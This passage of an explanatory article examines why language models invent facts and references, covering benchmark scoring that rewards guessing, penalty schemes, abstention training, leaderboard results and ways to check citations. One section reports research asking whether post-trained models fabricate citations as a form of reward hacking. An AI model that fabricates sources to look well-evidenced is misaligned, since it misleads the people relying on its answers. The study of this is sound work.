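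They then deliberately miscalibrated some small language models by repeating part of the training text. Repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training cut one model's false statements by about 40 per cent. With two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. The study supports the link between singletons and inventions, but repetition is not a general remedy. Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the study for the journal, so it is not an entirely independent check.

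The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that nearly all of them are false. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this leaves a model practically no chance of discovering anything. They therefore assume that some unseen statements are more plausible than others. If each of these has a one-in-four chance of being true, the model will write about three falsehoods for every discovery. In their experiments on materials and DNA, models trained on data with more singletons made more discoveries, so removing rare facts to prevent inventions could also reduce discoveries.

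### Can the result explain invented references?

Nobody has proved that the argument about birthdays extends to rarely cited papers. Kalai and Vempala themselves see no statistical need for models to invent titles. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, their institutions' websites and several indexes, so it is not a singleton.

The extension works better for the details of a reference. A paper's title may appear in ten places, but its page numbers may appear only in the one article that cites it. If 300 of 1,000 page ranges in the training text appeared only once, by the same reasoning we would expect about 30 per cent of the page ranges a base model supplies to be wrong. This fits Niimi's finding that page numbers were unreliable even for papers whose titles GPT-4.1 got right. Developers also remove duplicate pages from training text, which may reduce several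 mentions to one.

But singletons can't be the main explanation for invented references. GPT-4.1's accuracy only reached its midpoint at about 90 citations, far more than one. Also, when someone asks for five papers on a subject, the model could choose five famous ones, whereas a request for a particular birthday leaves it no choice.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model is at fault, because a neural network stores publications less reliably than a database does. That seems more likely to me than a shortage of mentions.

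### What tests award for "I don't know"

These results apply to base models and may not hold after post-training. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The theorem implies that a chatbot that never invents anything must be miscalibrated as a predictor of text. This miscalibration is not a defect, because the chatbot only has to say "I don't know" more often than its training text did.

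Kalai and colleagues think that tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and on average it scores better if it has any chance of being right. The same applies to a model with web search whenever the search finds nothing.

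"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a partly invented answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. They choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can then expect a score of

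c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only if c is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 60 per cent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With other thresholds, the same model should sometimes answer:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
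| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT exam used to have them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the point about guessing isn't new either. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to put stated penalties into the main benchmarks. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but they have little influence compared with hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

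### Two models on SimpleQA

In its summary of the research, OpenAI illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below show the published percentages, and the last two apply penalties to them.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
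| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. If the deduction were a full point, a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score zero and beat both models.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the same questions with and without a sentence saying that only correct answers would earn credit. Without it, the model answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. With it, the model declined almost none and got 21.8 per cent right and 76.7 per cent wrong. The added sentence thus led the model to answer about 62 more questions per 100, which produced about 6 more correct answers and 56 more errors.

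Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often they guess. The comparison doesn't show that accuracy tests made o4-mini guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also released the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy, so the accuracy score can't have been decisive.

### From benchmarks to released chatbots

OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed explanation is that developers choose training data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the scoring of a major benchmark and measuring what developers then do.

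Kalai and colleagues tested whether judging models by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a useful safeguard. They had four leading models of the time answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four. Grok 4's accuracy dropped from 49 to 36 per cent, but its average score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.02 to 0.21. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score under every rule.

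The last result is less impressive than it sounds. When the stated rule had no penalty, the researchers used a different safeguard that picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. A developer could do the same on an ordinary accuracy test. Telling the models the penalty was also not enough by itself. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they were still guessing far too often.

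Pressure to guess may also come from post-training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the people who rate answers at that stage, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. If so, models would learn to sound sure even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, such as by supplying references that look like scholarship but don't exist. Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it.

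Asking for citations, which Naser's audit had not properly tested, sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a weaker effect, so length alone can't explain the increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring program on the surface features of citations, with no data on which ones were real. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

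One would expect all of this if post-training rewards the appearance of evidence. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting the data, that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that invents citations to comply with a request would produce the same pattern. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward is responsible is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require changing only the reward during training.

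### Training models to abstain

Other researchers have changed the reward, though for factual questions rather than citations. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that favours admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. Before this training, Qwen3-8B rarely abstained. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA and 27.5 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It would have got most of these questions wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent of its earlier value.

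*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards worked best, particularly for larger models. Together these experiments are good evidence that rewards affect guessing, the part of the incentive argument that a laboratory can test.

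An obvious scoring rule can fail in training. *KARL* (2026) examines one that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model attempts each question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight attempts are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average is −0.75, so both abstentions are above it and become more likely. Once all eight attempts are "I don't know", none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from them. It may then keep declining questions that it could have learned to answer.

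Changing the reward for abstaining doesn't remove the problem, because in a group with no correct answers, any reward higher than the one for a wrong answer has the same effect. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically and calls its results a "dynamical caveat" to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. A score that makes abstaining the best choice in principle can still be a poor training signal.

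*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to avoid the collapse in models that search the web, by tying the reward for abstaining to the model's estimated chance of success on each question. If that chance is 80 per cent, abstaining earns a basic reward of only 0.2, so answering is the better choice. At 20 per cent, abstaining earns 0.8. A further penalty applies when the model starts to abstain too much.

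### Is invention inevitable?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that basic limits on computation and flaws in the data guarantee some hallucination, and that poor incentives make it worse. Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject reading their own paper as support for this view, although its title seems to suggest it. In the later preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

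Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent anything. The counterexample also applies to arguments based on problems that no computer can solve, since the program can give the same answer to those.

The counterexample is correct but proves little, because nobody would pay for such a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid output. Developers therefore have to weigh the wrong answers they avoid against the correct answers they give up. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, declining to answer avoided 56 errors per 100 questions and lost only about 6 correct answers.

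The better a model can tell which of its answers are wrong, the fewer correct answers it gives up by declining when unsure. This can be difficult because some errors look much like real recall in the model's internal activity. More knowledge doesn't necessarily make it easier. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline, while one that has learned some must judge whether it knows enough to answer.

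## What newer models, web search and checking have changed

A model invents less if it gets more questions right or declines more of the questions it would get wrong. Newer models have improved on both since the cases of 2023 and 2024, though a new version sometimes improves on one and gets worse on the other. Many chatbots now also search the web as they answer.

### More knowledge, and sometimes more guessing

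AA-Omniscience, the factual test by Jackson and colleagues, gives models no search tool. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero. In November 2025 the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79 per cent correct and a net score of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and left about 9 per cent unanswered or partly answered. The improvement is probably larger than the scores indicate, because the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

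The test's hallucination rate is easier to misread because it leaves out correct answers. GPT-5.5 led an earlier Artificial Analysis board with 57 per cent correct. At that accuracy, a hallucination rate of 86 per cent would mean wrong answers to 86 per cent of the remaining 43 questions in every 100, or about 37 per cent of all questions. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate works out at about 57 per cent (12 out of 21), although the model gets only about one question in eight wrong.

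Artificial Analysis (2026) published figures in September for the two previous versions of Fable. The rows for wrong and unanswered questions below follow from the published percentages, as does the rate for Fable 5.2:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 (newer questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 67.2% | 79% |
| Wrong | 22.0% | 23.8% | 12% |
| Unanswered or partly correct | 12.6% | 9.0% | 9% |
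| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% | 57% |

Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5 but also guessed more often, and both had a net score of 43. Similarly, The Decoder reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, gained 7 points on its predecessor while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent. Fable 5.2, by contrast, gave many more correct answers and about half as many wrong ones.

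Small changes in these scores don't mean much. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June, before the later score of 43. The company replaced its grading models in August and noted a slight increase in scores on the tests it had updated. The three-point difference may therefore come from the change in grading models.

Google has gone furthest in getting models to decline to answer. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the current leaderboard, at 4 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 88 per cent a year earlier. The questions have changed since then, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

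Gemini probably gets fewer answers right because of this caution. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, from 67 down to 64, so Argon's net score can't be above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, Argon got at most about 66 per cent of the questions right. Per 100 questions, it gave at least 12 fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2, but at most 4 wrong answers, compared with Fable's 12.

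Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If the penalty were 3 points, as Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 75 per cent, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Argon would beat that with only half of the questions right.

LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the next lowest rate, 8 per cent. Artificial Analysis generally finds that accuracy rises strongly with size among open models, so a model this small is unlikely to answer many questions correctly, but it evidently can decline to answer. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate, and the smallest models could in principle have the lowest rates.

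### Scores that count inventions

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, and some now do. The Intelligence Index, a general ranking by Artificial Analysis, bases 10 per cent of a model's score on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent on a low hallucination rate on the same questions. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, is stricter. Models produce legal documents from a set of source files, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion.

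However, the index's formula is flawed because it can lower a model's score for answering more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered three of the nine questions per 100 that it had left unanswered, and made no new mistakes. It would then have 82 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. But the denominator of the hallucination rate would shrink to 18 questions, raising the rate from 57 to 67 per cent. The two components together would contribute 9.87 points to the index instead of 10.04. The net score doesn't have this flaw and would rise from 67 to 70.

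The flaw matters more as models improve. A few extra correct answers hardly changed the denominator when a model got 40 per cent of the questions right, but they change it a lot when only a fifth of the questions are left in it.

### What web search repairs

Search has almost solved short factual questions whose answers are on the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that a reasoning version of GPT-5 with search answered 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA correctly. About 3 per cent of the test's answers are probably faulty, so little room for improvement remains. Grok 4, without search, got 49 per cent.

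People also ask chatbots for longer answers with sources, and these are much harder to get right. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, a test that starts from 950 questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. One question is how statisticians handle incomplete observations when they study survival times. A second model reads each of the chatbot's first two answers and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text.

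For all subjects except programming, a judging program then checks up to five claims from each answer. It searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds and can open full web pages and PDFs instead of relying on search snippets. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

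One of the claims that failed was about SimpleQA itself. The chatbot cited the right paper with the right details, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Web search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These were leading models at the end of 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. The rate fell most for Opus on medical guidelines, from 85.6 to 29.2 per cent. It rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons, for GPT-5.2 on law (from 33.5 to 35.6 per cent) and for Opus on programming (from 25.7 to 29.0 per cent), but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

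The averages hide what kind of error search removes. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also published the share of claims with a faulty reference. Subtracting it from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that have a sound reference but no support in it:

| Research questions | Faulty reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
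| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed about four fifths of the faulty references for both models. With GPT-5.2, however, the share of all claims citing a real source that did not support them hardly changed. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from 66 to 49 per cent, but there were more such claims with search. A person who checked only that GPT-5.2's sources existed would therefore have accepted nearly as many unsupported claims with search as without it.

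Opus did much better, which Fan and colleagues think is probably because it cited different kinds of sources. The models could not open PDFs directly from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus more often cited encyclopedic pages, which it could read. If this explanation is right, some of Opus's advantage came from choosing easier sources, which may not suit a scientist who wants references for a paper.

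### How bad a 30 per cent rate is

A claim can be true and still fail because the cited page doesn't contain it, so the 30 per cent figure does not mean that 30 per cent of what Opus wrote was false. True claims are particularly likely to fail this way without search, when a model has to recall both a fact and where it might have come from.

The judge also makes mistakes. It bases its decisions on short excerpts, so it may miss a supporting sentence in a long paper. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from the research questions by hand, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on whether each claim was supported 87.9 per cent of the time. The students agreed with each other only slightly more often, on 92.5 per cent of claims, but an error rate of around 12 per cent is still large when measuring a quantity of 30 per cent.

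The overall averages also combine two ways of counting hallucinations. In programming, the judge marks a whole answer as a hallucination if it contains any invented package or function, while in the other subjects it counts individual claims. Comparing models on the same subject is therefore more reliable than comparing their overall averages.

Without search or reasoning, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5, with an average rate of 58.8 per cent compared with 71.8 per cent. The largest model in a family also did better than the smallest. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4 per cent with no reasoning to 25.7 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. But the rate was higher at the medium setting than at the low one, and for Opus the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

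Longer conversations made the problem worse in the subjects with citations. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. It would therefore be sensible to check a reference in a new conversation, where the earlier answer isn't part of the model's input. In programming, the error rate tended to fall in later answers, apparently because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

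HalluHard's two checks can't detect a source whose content is made up. If a chatbot had described the symptoms of bixonimania and cited one of the fake papers that Osmanovic Thunström's team posted, the reference would have been correct and the paper would have supported the claim. The same goes for Google's overview of the nonexistent *Encanto* sequel, which matched the fan page it came from. Catching such errors requires judging whether the source is reliable, which counting supported claims doesn't involve.

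### Ways to check a reference

A reader who receives a reference from a chatbot can check it in several ways, which catch different failures:

| Check | Article does not exist | Real article, wrong details | Real article does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the link | Only if the link is dead or leads to another title | Sometimes | No |
| Look up the title in a database | Usually | Yes, if one compares the details | No |
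| Ask several models | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Ask one model several times | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Read the source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Opening the link is the weakest way to check a reference. In Linardon's study, most of the DOIs on invented references led to real articles on other subjects, so the reader also has to compare the article's title with the one in the reference.

A database lookup is much better. In the audit by Naser, a second model searched the web for 75 of the references that the lookup had accepted and found every one. The lookup's rejections were less reliable, since some of those references were real. Failing to find a reference is therefore a reason to search further, especially for old books, reports and works in other languages. But a bare entry in Google Scholar does not prove that an article exists.

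Reading the source is the only check in the table that covers all three failures, but it is slow. The two students who checked HalluHard's judge needed about ten hours for about 120 claims, or roughly five minutes per claim. They were reading academic papers, and checking a claim about a news article would take less time. Programs like HalluHard's judge can do some of this work cheaply. The judge's web searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, and running its small OpenAI model costs extra.

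### Agreement and repetition

Readers with many references to check may benefit from discarding the suspicious ones first. Agreement between models was a useful filter in Naser's audit, where 95.6 per cent of the titles produced by three or more models matched a real publication. Most of the improvement came from agreement with a second model, which raised the share from 16.5 to 87.4 per cent.

The models should come from different companies, though. Of the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano supplied, 54 per cent appeared in both models' lists. For most pairs of models, the overlap was only 15 to 25 per cent. Closely related models have probably learned from much the same text and may make some of the same mistakes.

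Naser's detailed figures are also a reason to treat the 95.6 per cent with caution. Of the titles given by three or four models, about 92 per cent were real publications, compared with 97 per cent of those given by five or more. For the overall figure to be 95.6 per cent, roughly three quarters of the shared titles must have come from at least five of the ten models. That could happen if the models all cited the same few famous papers, or if the count includes their choices from the supplied lists of real papers.

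A simpler check is to ask the same model three times. In Naser's test, 88.9 per cent of the references that recurred were real, compared with 28.6 per cent of those that did not. The check catches random guesses, but if a strong false association leads the model to make the same mistake every time, repetition makes the mistake look more trustworthy.

Both filters discard real references along with bad ones. For example, if three answers contain 10 references that recur and 20 that appear only once, Naser's rates imply that the reader keeps about 9 real references and 1 bad one. The reader also discards about 14 bad references and 6 real ones, losing two fifths of the real references. Naser does not report how many references the filters removed, so the actual loss is unknown. It may be higher than in this example, because the strict matching rule counted many real references with small errors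 as hallucinations.

The loss is also uneven. The filters work best for famous papers, which models most often agree on but a researcher in the field will already know. An obscure but relevant article is likely to appear in only one answer, so the filters are more likely to remove it.

Naser also trained a program to recognise bad references from their text alone. It was right 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for simply labelling every reference as real. The bad references tended to have fewer authors, and only 5 per cent of them contained "et al.", compared with 22 per cent of the good ones. The program could help people decide which references to look up first. But the strict rule also counted a reference as bad if the chatbot left out a real article's co-authors, so the program may partly be detecting careless references rather than invented ones. It also performed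 worse when Naser tested it on models that it had not been trained on.

### Asking a model to abstain

Users can easily add "say so if you don't know" to a question, and GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA show how many errors a model can avoid by declining to answer. The Gemini 4 results suggest that developers can build much of this caution into a model, so users don't have to ask for it.

The instruction may be less effective when the rest of the request conflicts with it, as Naser's demand for at least eight papers did. A user who wants only real references may therefore do better to leave out the minimum number or say that an empty list is acceptable. Nobody has measured how much this helps with citations in current models.

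Whether a model declines to answer also depends on the subject. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, including some about artworks and research papers. Half of the works in those two groups were invented, and half were real but obscure, such as paintings by little-known artists in local galleries. The questions had the same wording for both. The models declined more often when the work was invented and made something up more often when it was real.

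Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training text, while an obscure real one appears in it occasionally. With the obscure title, the model may have enough information to start an answer but not enough to finish it correctly, as happened when someone asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy. A model can therefore do well on questions about made-up names, which are the easiest for researchers to write, and still invent details about a real local artist or a seldom-cited paper.
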